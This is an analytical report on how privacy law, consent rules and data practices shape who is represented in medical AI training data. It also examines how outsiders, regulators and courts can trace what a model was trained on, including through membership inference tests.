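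Here $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. The weights add up to 10,000, and the square of that sum is 100 million. The squared weights add up to 9,500 × 0.277 + 500 × 100, or about 52,600. Dividing 100 million by 52,600 gives about 1,900. An average over the 10,000 reweighted records is therefore about as precise as one over 1,900 records drawn evenly from both regions, if patients vary about as much in each.

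By the same formula, if the company adds 1,000 northern records and reweights again, the effective sample rises from 1,900 to 1,909, whereas adding 1,000 southern records raises it to about 5,200. So a law that blocks a few hundred records from a scarce group can reduce the effective sample more than one that blocks thousands from a group the dataset already covers well.

### Where the patients come from

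Health records are a good place to look for an effect of the law, because they are sensitive data and the transfer rules are strictest for them. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of AI tools that hospitals were already using. Of the 164 with patients from a single country, 28.7% studied patients in China, 18.9% in the United States, 6.7% in Britain and 6.1% in South Korea. None studied patients in a low-income country.

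Dividing those figures by each country's share of world population gives ratios of about 1.7 for China, 4.5 for the United States, 8 for Britain and 10 for South Korea. Britain and South Korea have much stricter general privacy laws than the United States, so the strict-law theory predicts the opposite. The count is limited because it covers studies rather than individual patients, and because it describes the people the tools were tried on, who may differ from the people whose data trained them.

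*Gender and racial bias unveiled* covers 390 published studies and counts clinical AI models by where they came from, which allows a comparison with the EU. The population shares and ratios below are approximate.

| Origin of the model | Share of models | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea | 10.9% | 2.1% | 5 |
| United States | 17.7% | 4.2% | 4 |
| European Union | 21.7% | 5.5% | 4 |
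| United Kingdom | 3.0% | 0.8% | 4 |
| China, Taiwan and Hong Kong | 31.8% | 18% | 2 |
| South America | 3.3% | 5.3% | 0.6 |
| India and Pakistan | 2.0% | 21% | 0.1 |

The EU and the United States are equally represented, though only the EU has the GDPR. India and Pakistan are nearly absent, though neither had a modern general data protection law in force when researchers built these models. A model isn't always trained on patients from the country where it was built, since a team in Milan can use American scans. But only 16% of the models used open data registries, so most teams probably used data from patients closer to home.

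*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of decision-support tools for doctors, includes 50 studies. Sixteen were American and seven came from EU countries, although the EU has more people than the United States. These numbers are so small that a few more papers from Germany would change the comparison. The gap is narrower in *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, which includes 19 American studies, 17 from the EU and none from Africa.

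For devices on the market, information about testing is better than information about training. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at eye-imaging AI on sale in Europe, Australia and the United States and found 192 datasets that researchers had used to validate it. The United States supplied 39, China 27, Britain and India 15 each, and France and Singapore 13 each. France and Britain both supplied more per head than the United States. However, eight of the 192 were versions of Messidor, a French collection of retina photographs that predates the GDPR, and these may account for most of France's total.

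Old collections like this are common in medical imaging and make the effect of any recent law hard to see. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026), in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, examined 45 public collections of abdominal scans and found that 51% of the cases were reused from another collection. One dataset from 2020 took 94% of its cases from a liver-tumour collection released in 2018. About three-quarters of the material came from North America and Europe. Most mammography studies also rely on a few familiar datasets, including a British one from the 1990s and a Portuguese one from about 2012, according to *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection*. New models are still trained on scans taken from European patients long before 2018, regardless of current law on scanning and sharing.

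### Ancestry in genomic collections

The skew is larger in genetics. Alicia Martin and colleagues reported in 2019 that people of European ancestry made up about 79% of participants in genome-wide studies, which look for links between DNA variants and traits, but only about 16% of the world's population, a ratio close to 5. Trait predictions based on such studies, tested on UK Biobank volunteers, were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for people of European ancestry, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

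A large part of this group lives under the GDPR or the British version of it. Melinda Mills and Charles Rahal found that about 72% of discoveries in these studies came from participants in three countries: the United States, Britain and Iceland. Iceland, which has about 400,000 people and applies the GDPR, is on the list because the company deCODE started recruiting volunteers there in the 1990s and eventually enrolled more than half of the adults.

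Figures on individual collections are less reliable. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* puts Asian patients at 1.4% of the Cancer Genome Atlas, an American tumour collection, which would give the United States a ratio of about 0.2. But *A new era of precision diagnosis and treatment for lung cancer* describes the lung part of the same collection as mostly white and Asian. Both papers are reviews that repeat figures from other sources.

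Representation is hard to measure partly because many datasets lack demographic information about the people in them. According to *Medical AI in the Americas* (2026), fewer than 7% of the 181 datasets in PhysioNet, a popular repository, report race, ethnicity, sex or gender, and age together. Only 3.6% of the files for AI devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration disclose race or ethnicity, according to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*.

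Strict law could contribute to gaps in ethnicity data. In the data behind *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 56% of American studies reported patients' ethnicity, and the remaining figures work out at about 7% for studies from elsewhere. American funders have long required researchers to record race and ethnicity. In the EU, ethnicity is sensitive data, and French and Swedish hospitals don't normally record it. Most of the non-American studies weren't European, so European rules and practices can't fully explain the difference. But where ethnicity isn't recorded, a European dataset could be badly skewed by ancestry without anybody being able to show it.

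### When a model meets patients from elsewhere

Under-representation matters if models work less well on the people missing from the data. Chen and colleagues found that AI tools were right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where developers had built them, compared with 77.3% for doctors. When hospitals used the tools elsewhere, they lost that advantage, scoring 74.1% to the doctors' 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

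These are averages over different tools and different patients. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a single neural network on British patients to detect Covid-19 from blood tests and vital signs, then tested it at two hospitals in Vietnam. They scored it by AUC, the ranking measure also used for Delphi-2M, on which a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Using the measurements available in both countries, it scored between 0.76 and 0.82 at British hospitals, 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi. In Ho Chi Minh City it caught 91% of infected patients, but only because it flagged almost everybody, including 86% of those without the virus.

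The reason may not be ancestry or nationality. The Vietnamese hospitals specialised in infectious diseases and took the most severe cases, so about 70% of their patients had Covid, compared with 4% to 12% at the British hospitals. The patients without Covid were presumably ill with something else that also affected their blood.

Fine-tuning the model on part of the Ho Chi Minh City data recovered some of the lost performance. It then scored 0.71 there and 0.65 in Hanoi. A model trained from scratch on the same local data scored 0.66 in Ho Chi Minh City, so training on the British data first still helped. This is encouraging for countries with strict export rules, because a hospital can fine-tune a foreign model on its own computers.

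Two other cases show that a shared legal system does little to help a model work on new patients. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* reports that a Dutch model predicting whether a child's transplanted kidney will survive had a ten-year AUC of 0.77 on Dutch patients, 0.63 on German ones and 0.60 on French ones, although all three countries apply the GDPR. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a fracture study in which the share of healthy patients a model correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70% when it was tested on an older group of trauma patients. Distance doesn't always reduce performance. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* cites an eye-disease model trained in Singapore that maintained its performance in Zambia.

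### Languages and countries on the web

Dividing a language's share of web pages by its speakers' share of the world's population gives a rough measure of how well they are represented in web text. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web go into many training sets, publishes the main language of the pages it collects. English has recently made up a little over 40% of them, German and French around 5% each, and Hindi about 0.2%. German speakers are under 2% of the world's population, so the ratio is about 3 for German, compared with about 0.03 for Hindi. The GDPR protects most German speakers, and India's new law still doesn't apply in full.

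Developers then filter the text, which can affect representation far more than the law does. Nearly 90% of the training data Meta reported for Llama 2 in 2023 was English and 0.17% was German, about a thirtieth of German's share of Common Crawl. Later models have used many more languages, even though the GDPR is no less strict.

Older evidence on images shows a similar pattern. In 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, Shreya Shankar and colleagues at Google estimated that 45% of the images in ImageNet, the best-known image training set of the time, came from the United States. About 2% came from India and 1% from China.

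Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets from 1990 to 2024. They found that the number of languages and countries represented kept growing, but that relative coverage had not significantly improved since 2013. There is no sign in this flat trend of a large shift away from Europeans after the GDPR, though a smaller one might not be obvious.

Medical text is more skewed toward English than the general web. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* notes that the main datasets that pair scans with written reports are overwhelmingly in English. Models trained mostly on English can treat a Spanish report as quite different from an English report of the same illness.

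### Is the law the cause?

The same skew appears within a single country, which is the best evidence against a simple legal explanation. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) looked at American studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained AI to make diagnoses. They could identify the home state of at least one group of patients in 56 studies. California appeared in 22 of these, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while 34 states didn't appear in any. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the work, about 60% of the studies relied on those three states alone.

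Massachusetts has about 2% of Americans and appeared in 27% of the studies, a ratio of about 13. Texas has almost 9% of the population but appeared in only one study, a ratio of 0.2. The same federal health-privacy law applies in both states. California also has its own medical privacy law, which is stricter than the federal one in several respects. The three states all have famous university hospitals with digital records and AI researchers nearby.

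Wealth and digital record-keeping probably explain most of the differences between countries too. A hospital that keeps paper files can't contribute to a dataset, whatever the law allows. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern within China and the United States, where the patients came mostly from affluent regions or cities.

China's share of datasets over time is also a weak test of whether strict law reduces representation. An older count, reported in Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk*, attributed 40.8% of datasets to the United States and 13.7% to China. China passed a strict privacy law in 2021, yet it leads the United States in two newer counts, one by Chen and colleagues and one in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*. It trails in the counts for eye-imaging and decision-support tools. The studies used different methods, and much of the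 newer data predates the law. Still, it is hard to argue that strict law alone keeps a country's patients out of training data.

The law more plausibly prevents researchers from pooling data across borders. Only seven of the 171 studies in Chen and colleagues' review combined patients from several countries, and those seven covered 1% of all patients. *BRIDGE pilot study* reports that experts needed a 30-step procedure to describe how to exchange health data lawfully between the EU and the United States. *Toward Responsible and Sustainable Data Sharing in Large-scale Cohort-based Genomic Research* describes the extra paperwork that British, Chinese, Nordic and American rules create for genetic projects. Barriers to pooling most affect small patient groups. Stockholm, Boston and Shanghai each have plenty of patients with common lung diseases, but a useful dataset on a rare one may need patients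 from all three.

A direct test would compare a country whose law changed on a known date with a similar country whose law didn't. In 2018 Ireland made explicit consent the default for health research, while Sweden kept relying on ethics approval. Researchers could compare who appeared in Irish and Swedish research datasets before and after that change. The counts above weren't designed for this, and one review, *Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications*, explicitly declines to treat country as a cause.

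The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz ran this kind of test on tracking data, not AI training sets. They compared online travel sites that had to follow the GDPR with ones that didn't, before and after May 2018. The number of cookies the sites could observe fell by about 12.5%, because some visitors refused tracking. The visitors who remained were easier to follow over time, so the Europeans the GDPR removed from this commercial dataset were not a random sample.

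### Who says yes

That result suggests a skew that wouldn't show up in a count of countries. If people have to agree before anyone uses their records, the dataset includes only the people who agreed.

In a trial published in 2005, Cornelia Junghans and colleagues wrote to 510 English patients with angina. Half, chosen at random, had to reply if they wanted to take part (opt-in). The researchers contacted the rest unless they refused (opt-out). Half of the opt-out group came to the clinic, compared with 38% of the opt-in group. Among those who came, 9% of the opt-in patients had trouble with everyday activities, compared with 20% of the opt-out patients. Because the letters were assigned at random, the consent rule must have caused most of the difference between the groups.

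The effect can be much larger when patients are very ill. A Canadian stroke registry asked patients or their families for consent, and at best about half agreed. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that 6.9% of the patients who joined died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't. A model trained on the registry would greatly underestimate how often stroke patients die in hospital.

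Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 such studies in 2009 and found that people who consented differed from those who didn't in age, sex, income and health, but the direction of these differences varied from study to study. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction. Volunteers also differ from the public. Ramanan and colleagues point out that the average UK Biobank participant is healthier and better educated than the average Briton.

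So an Irish dataset may represent Irish patients less well than a Swedish dataset represents Swedish patients. Datasets from two countries with the same consent rules may also differ because, according to *Federated, governed, and interoperable*, some member states accept one broad consent to future genomic research and others require ethics approval for each new use. Web scraping avoids this problem because scrapers collect data without asking anyone for consent.

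### The risk of collecting more

Collecting more data from an under-represented group can hurt the people it is meant to help. A hacker who got into 14,000 customer profiles at the DNA-testing company 23andMe mainly targeted people of Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish descent. The hacker obtained ancestry details and relatives' names, but not the DNA itself. Ramanan and colleagues also describe a dataset in which minorities are well represented. Since 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security has sped up its DNA collection, adding more than 1.5 million people to the national police database, most of them people of colour.

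Companies trying to fix a bias have also behaved badly. Google wanted its phones to recognise dark-skinned faces better, and in 2019 the New York Daily News reported that the company's contractors had scanned the faces of homeless people in Atlanta in return for five-dollar gift cards. Google suspended the work.

Misusing people's data can make their underrepresentation worse. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for research on diabetes and later learned that scientists had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University paid $700,000 to settle the case in 2010. The Navajo Nation had already banned genetic research on its members in 2002. People who have reason to distrust researchers are less likely to volunteer, so strong protection may improve representation in the long run, even if it reduces the number of records at first.

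Reweighting also creates a privacy risk. In the two-region example, a developer who samples according to the weights trains the model on each southern record about 19 times as often as on a northern one. Models tend to memorise repeated data, so the records of the 500 southern patients would probably be the easiest to extract.

### The EU's rule on sensitive data and bias

The EU's AI Act allows limited use of sensitive data to look for bias. As first passed, the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, and it wasn't due to apply until August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. In January the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to allow such use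 only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that limit. For AI that isn't high-risk, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

Six conditions apply in every case:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
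- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

Suppose a Stockholm hospital suspects that its lung-cancer software misses more tumours in patients of Somali origin. The original permission would have covered only the software's developer, but the new one also lets the hospital compare the software's results across ethnic groups itself. The hospital should be able to meet the first condition, because synthetic data are poor at reproducing small groups. But it would still have to find out its patients' ethnic origin, which it has probably never recorded.

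The rule is less useful for correcting the bias. Adding the records of several thousand Somali patients to the training set might count as correction, but the hospital would have to delete them afterwards, and the software's next version might need them again. The ban on access by others also seems to stop hospitals from pooling these records. Federated learning would help only if exchanging model updates didn't count as giving access to the data.

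One hospital may have too few cases to show whether tumour-detection software works worse for a particular group of patients. If the software misses 10% of tumours overall but four of the 20 among the hospital's Somali patients, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 13% of the time.

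## Can outsiders trace and check what a model was trained on?

If a hospital's software misses more tumours in one group of patients, the hospital will want to know whether the developer trained it on any scans from that group. Usually only the developer knows. A model is auditable if outsiders can find out what data went into it and check that data.

Suppose doctors at a clinic in country X notice that a new chatbot describes a rare lung disease in phrases from their own reports. They suspect that the developer trained on their patients' records. How well they can check this depends on how much information about the model's training is available to outsiders.

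| Level of access | Who can look | What it can settle about the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Anyone | Whether the developer admits to using private data of this general kind |
| Records open to an auditor | Regulators, or an auditor the developer lets in | Whether contracts and files list the clinic, or a broker that dealt with it |
| The data themselves | Experts under a court order or agreement, or anyone if the dataset is public | Whether particular reports are in the dataset the developer provides |

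### What the EU makes developers publish

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

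The template covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, users' data and synthetic data. How much the clinic would learn from it depends on how its records reached the developer:

- **In a public dataset.** The developer has to name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind that it used. If it took a billion images from public datasets, the threshold would be 30 million images. The American collection of 100,000 chest X-rays would be 300 times too small.
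- **Under a licence from the clinic.** The developer only has to state that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- **Through a data broker.** The developer names the dataset only if its use is publicly known. Otherwise it gives a general description.
- **From the clinic's website.** The developer lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took. Small companies can list fewer. A clinic's site would hardly ever make the list.
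- **From patients who pasted their reports into a chatbot.** The developer states whether it trained on users' data and describes the services that collected them.

Developers mention the countries their data come from only if that information is readily available and relevant. A developer could therefore fill in the form honestly without naming a country its data came from. The Commission accepted this because it wanted to protect trade secrets and the Act requires only a summary. It recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell people with a legitimate interest whether they scraped a particular site.

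### What developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that a January 2026 search found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored five documents for other models against 242 criteria. The document for Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, scored best, with an A for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which wasn't labelled as an EU summary, got a D. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

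A developer can score well on transparency even if outsiders can't trace its data. The image generator Bria got 87%, partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. A developer that had licensed the clinic's records could score just as well without mentioning the clinic.

Most of the big developers have since published something. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that the lab thinks should have one. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. Pleias, a small developer, got an A+ for both. The lab also designed the grading scale, so the grades are one team's judgement.

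The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no developer had listed the domains it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every month or two, so nobody can look up whether a particular page was included without knowing the version.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out a month after enforcement began and has the same gaps. It names Common Crawl as its only large public dataset but doesn't give the version. It lists categories, such as "legal and government resources" and document-hosting services, rather than domains. OpenAI describes the private data it got from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which doesn't tell the clinic whether any of the data were medical. The summary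 is more helpful about user data. It states that OpenAI may train on people's ChatGPT conversations, subject to their settings, so a patient who pasted in a report has some reason to check her settings.

The AI Office is investigating whether developers comply, according to the tracker, which cites the news site Euractiv. The office can order corrections, but it won't check whether a developer used a particular work or record. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, rightsholders still have to prove in court that a developer used their content, and disclosure in the EU may expose developers to legal claims elsewhere. That gives developers a reason to be vague, because a source they disclose in the EU could be used as evidence in a California lawsuit.

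### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including those released since 2022. Developers must publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, the use of synthetic data, and whether the datasets contain personal information.

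The clinic might do better under California's AB 2013 than under the EU template, because it owns its own records. But the law requires only a "high-level summary". The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and didn't describe individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems together. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

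xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its property by making it reveal trade secrets. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what to collect. California replies that these are ordinary facts about a product, which help people choose between chatbots, and that xAI hasn't identified one secret it would have to publish.

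A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. California's defence is strongest if the law requires little disclosure, because xAI's trade secrets argument would be much stronger if the state insisted on the name of every dataset. A win for California may therefore not bring the clinic any closer to an answer.

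### What an auditor could find in the files

Data protection law requires records of details that the summaries leave out. Under the GDPR, a controller must keep a register of what it does with personal data, including the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, transfers abroad and planned deletion dates. It must also assess the risks before it uses health data on a large scale. The clinic can't demand these documents, though regulators can.

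An auditor with the register could see that the developer used lung patients' data, but might not see where the data came from, because the GDPR doesn't require the register to name sources. To trace the source, the auditor would need contracts, invoices and download logs.

A patient has a right to any information a developer has about where it got her data. But if the developer received the reports without names, it can reply that it can't tell which are hers. She may do better to start with the clinic. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who ask can generally find out exactly who received their data. The clinic would have to name the broker, and the broker would have to name its customers, as long as the data were still personal data in its hands. She can't trace her data this way if country X has no such right, or if it lets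 hospitals sell de-identified records freely, as the United States does.

Independent auditors for AI companies are only starting to appear. AVERI, an auditing organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for independent audits and publish summaries of them. Those audits will check compliance with a frontier model safety law, so auditors may never check whether the training data includes a clinic's records.

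### Looking at the data

An expert who has the training data can search it for a sentence from one of the clinic's reports. Anyone can do this for a few models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and since 2025 its OLMoTrace tool has matched the models' answers to passages in that data. For most commercial models, outsiders need a lawsuit to search the data. In their copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other newspapers sent experts to search OpenAI's training data on computers the company had set up for them.

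Even a court may not get a complete answer. In a copyright case against Meta in September 2026, the company identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If the clinic's experts searched a developer's data and found nothing, they would have the same doubt about whether the data was complete. The search would also be hard because a broker may have removed names and dates and reworded the text.

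Publishing the data would remove some of this doubt, but data protection law often makes that difficult. The artist who found her medical photographs in the LAION image collection could do so only because LAION had published it. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher, David Thiel, reported that the collection also linked to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it for eight months while it removed the links. Publication made both discoveries possible, but it also let anyone else find the same pictures. Under the GDPR, publication also needs its own legal basis and exception, so a developer that had trained on the clinic's reports could hardly publish them to prove it.

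Private inspection has obstacles too. If the auditor logs in from abroad, that may count as a cross-border data transfer. And an organisation that uses sensitive data to correct bias under the EU's AI Act is barred from letting any other party see that data, which seems to exclude an outside auditor checking the correction.

### When the law requires deletion

The GDPR lets a controller keep personal data only as long as it needs them. A developer that trained a model on a clinic's reports therefore has little excuse for keeping them once training is finished. After the developer deletes the reports, nobody can search them, but the model stays in use.

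X told the Irish High Court that it had deleted the European posts it used for Grok. The deletion protected the people who wrote them, but probably also means nobody outside X can now find out which posts the model was trained on.

The GDPR has an exception for data needed in legal claims, and a patient with a claim can ask the developer to keep her data instead of deleting them. But she would have to know that the developer has them, which is what she is trying to find out. Courts can also order companies to keep evidence. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspapers suing it wanted them. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

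A developer could delete the data and keep a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. The clinic could then calculate the codes for its own reports and compare them. This finds only exact copies, because changing a single comma changes the code. Regulators may regard the fingerprint of a patient's report as pseudonymised data, in which case the developer would need a reason to keep it too.

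Deletion duties can also discourage developers from looking for sensitive data. The Commission's proposed exception for such data would require them to remove what they identify, with proportionate effort. Hacker objects that this makes little sense without a standard for how hard they must look. A developer that barely searches avoids creating the record of sensitive data that a thorough search would produce, and so has nothing to show an auditor.

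### One model under three retention rules

Suppose a company trains the lung model in 2030 on 60,000 scans from Stockholm, 30,000 from Boston and 10,000 from Shanghai, and doctors start to suspect in 2035 that it misses a type of tumour. This time the company trained in a secure environment in Stockholm under a Health Data Space permit, bought de-identified scans from the Boston hospital, and had the Shanghai hospital train the model on its own computers.

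| Source | The data used for training | The paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Deleted within six months after the permit ends | The permit stays on public record |
| Boston | The company may keep them forever or delete them at any time | Whatever the company chose to keep |
| Shanghai | Still at the hospital, if it saved the version it used | Impact assessment and processing records for at least three years, so possibly gone by 2033 |

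If Stockholm's permit ended in 2031, an auditor in 2035 might find only Boston's scans, 30% of the total. She could check how Boston's radiologists labelled the tumours, but not whether Stockholm's had labelled them differently. She also couldn't count the patients with the tumour in the whole dataset, or retrain the model without one hospital's scans to see whether the problem disappeared.

The Stockholm authority can store the formula it used to select the records, which would let someone rebuild the dataset. The copy might not match the original, because the hospital may have corrected records and some patients may have opted out since then. Shanghai's scans may still exist, but giving a foreign auditor access to them could require going through China's export procedure.

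The auditor therefore sees most of the data from the patients with the weakest legal protection. If Boston's scans look fine, she may wrongly conclude that the rest were fine. The company could partly prevent this mistake by recording the number of scans, diagnoses, ages and scanner types at each hospital before it deletes anything, since totals like these are mostly anonymous. No rule requires it to do this in the same format in all three countries.

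### Testing the model itself

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can still test the model. One method, membership inference, uses the model's response to a record to estimate whether that record was in the training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced the method for machine learning in 2017, and one of their tests used hospital records from Texas.

For a language model, the simplest version measures how well it predicts a text. The model gives each next token a probability, and the tester calculates the average loss:

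$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is one of the clinic's reports, $T$ is its number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss means the model predicted the report well, perhaps because the developer trained on it. But "no acute abnormality" appears in thousands of radiology reports, so any model trained on some of them will predict it well. Better tests compare the loss with that of similar models trained without the report. An outsider can't train dozens of copies of a commercial chatbot, so this comparison is usually rough.

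These attacks have worked poorly on large models. Michael Duan, Anshuman Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five of them on open models with public training data and up to 12 billion weights. In most settings the attacks did barely better than guessing, probably because the training sets were huge and the models went through them only a few times.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr (2024) found a flaw in how researchers had measured them. In eight published benchmarks, the texts used in training differed in obvious ways, such as their dates, from the texts that weren't. Simple methods that didn't use the model could therefore tell the two groups apart better than the attacks did.

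Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. To make the attacks strong, they trained many comparison models with up to a billion weights each. The attacks worked, but in realistic conditions their AUC stayed below 0.7, where guessing gets 0.5. The study did not test frontier models, which are far larger.

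Suppose a test correctly flags 20% of the clinic's reports that a developer used and wrongly flags 10% of those the developer didn't use, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. If the developer used 100 of 1,000 reports, the test flags 20 of those and 90 of the other 900. Only 18% of the flagged reports were used, so no court should accept a flag as proof that the developer used a particular patient's report.

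But the clinic is asking about its whole collection, and weak signals from many reports add up. Suppose it compares 1,000 reports it shared with a broker with 1,000 similar reports it never shared, and gets an AUC of only 0.55. If the developer had used neither set, chance would produce a score that high less than once in 10,000 tries. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that pooling evidence this way could identify datasets a model had trained on when tests of single texts failed.

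A clinic that wants to test whether a model was trained on its reports needs similar reports that weren't used in training, and these are hard to find. If the clinic held back only its newest reports, the model might predict the older ones better because they use older terms. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of test, called membership inference, therefore can't normally prove that a developer used someone's data, since nobody can calculate how often it would give a positive result for a developer that hadn't.

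One suggestion is to plant evidence in advance. Before sharing its records, a clinic could write 1,000 fake reports, include one chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. If a chatbot was not trained on the records, the chance that it would predict the included report better than the other 999 is one in 1,000. The clinic would have to tell researchers which report was fake, and a careful filter might remove it. The method also doesn't work for records that have already been shared.

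Extraction, in which a tester gets the model to reproduce a text word for word, is stronger evidence, but it works mainly for text that appears many times in the training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of some famous books. A report on one patient probably appears only once, so extraction is less likely to work for it.

The tests also need some access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its loss on a report, but commercial chatbots generally don't show the probability their model assigns to a text that a user supplies. The clinic could therefore test DeepSeek's published weights more thoroughly than ChatGPT, although DeepSeek's summary got the lower grade.

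## What can a regulator inspect when the data or the developer is abroad?

A clinic that suspects a developer of training on its patients' reports can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand the developer's files without first proving the suspicion. Since 2023, several authorities have used these powers on AI developers, mostly American or Chinese companies. In the best-documented cases, the authorities received letters, policies and risk assessments, but no training data.

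### The powers on paper

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can demand | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | National data protection authorities | Any information they need, all relevant personal data, and entry to premises and equipment | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Technical documentation, further information, access to the model and its source code | August 2026 |
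| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and full access to training, validation and testing datasets | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The internet regulator and other agencies | An explanation of the training data's sources, scale and types, plus technical and data support | August 2023 |

Under the GDPR, a controller has to produce any personal data an authority asks for, wherever it stores the data. A company in Stockholm with its training set in Texas would have to fetch the data or let the authority log in. Refusing can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But inspectors can enter premises only in their own country, so they depend on what the company tells them about anything abroad. During the Irish inquiry into its data transfers, TikTok maintained for more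 than three years that it didn't store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025, weeks before the authority fined it €530 million, TikTok told the authority it had found some there.

The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models give it more access to the model than to the training data. Developers have to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and the Commission can ask follow-up questions. It can also test the model. The article on access mentions source code but not training data, so a developer could argue that it only has to describe the data. The Commission can still impose a strong sanction by requiring a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

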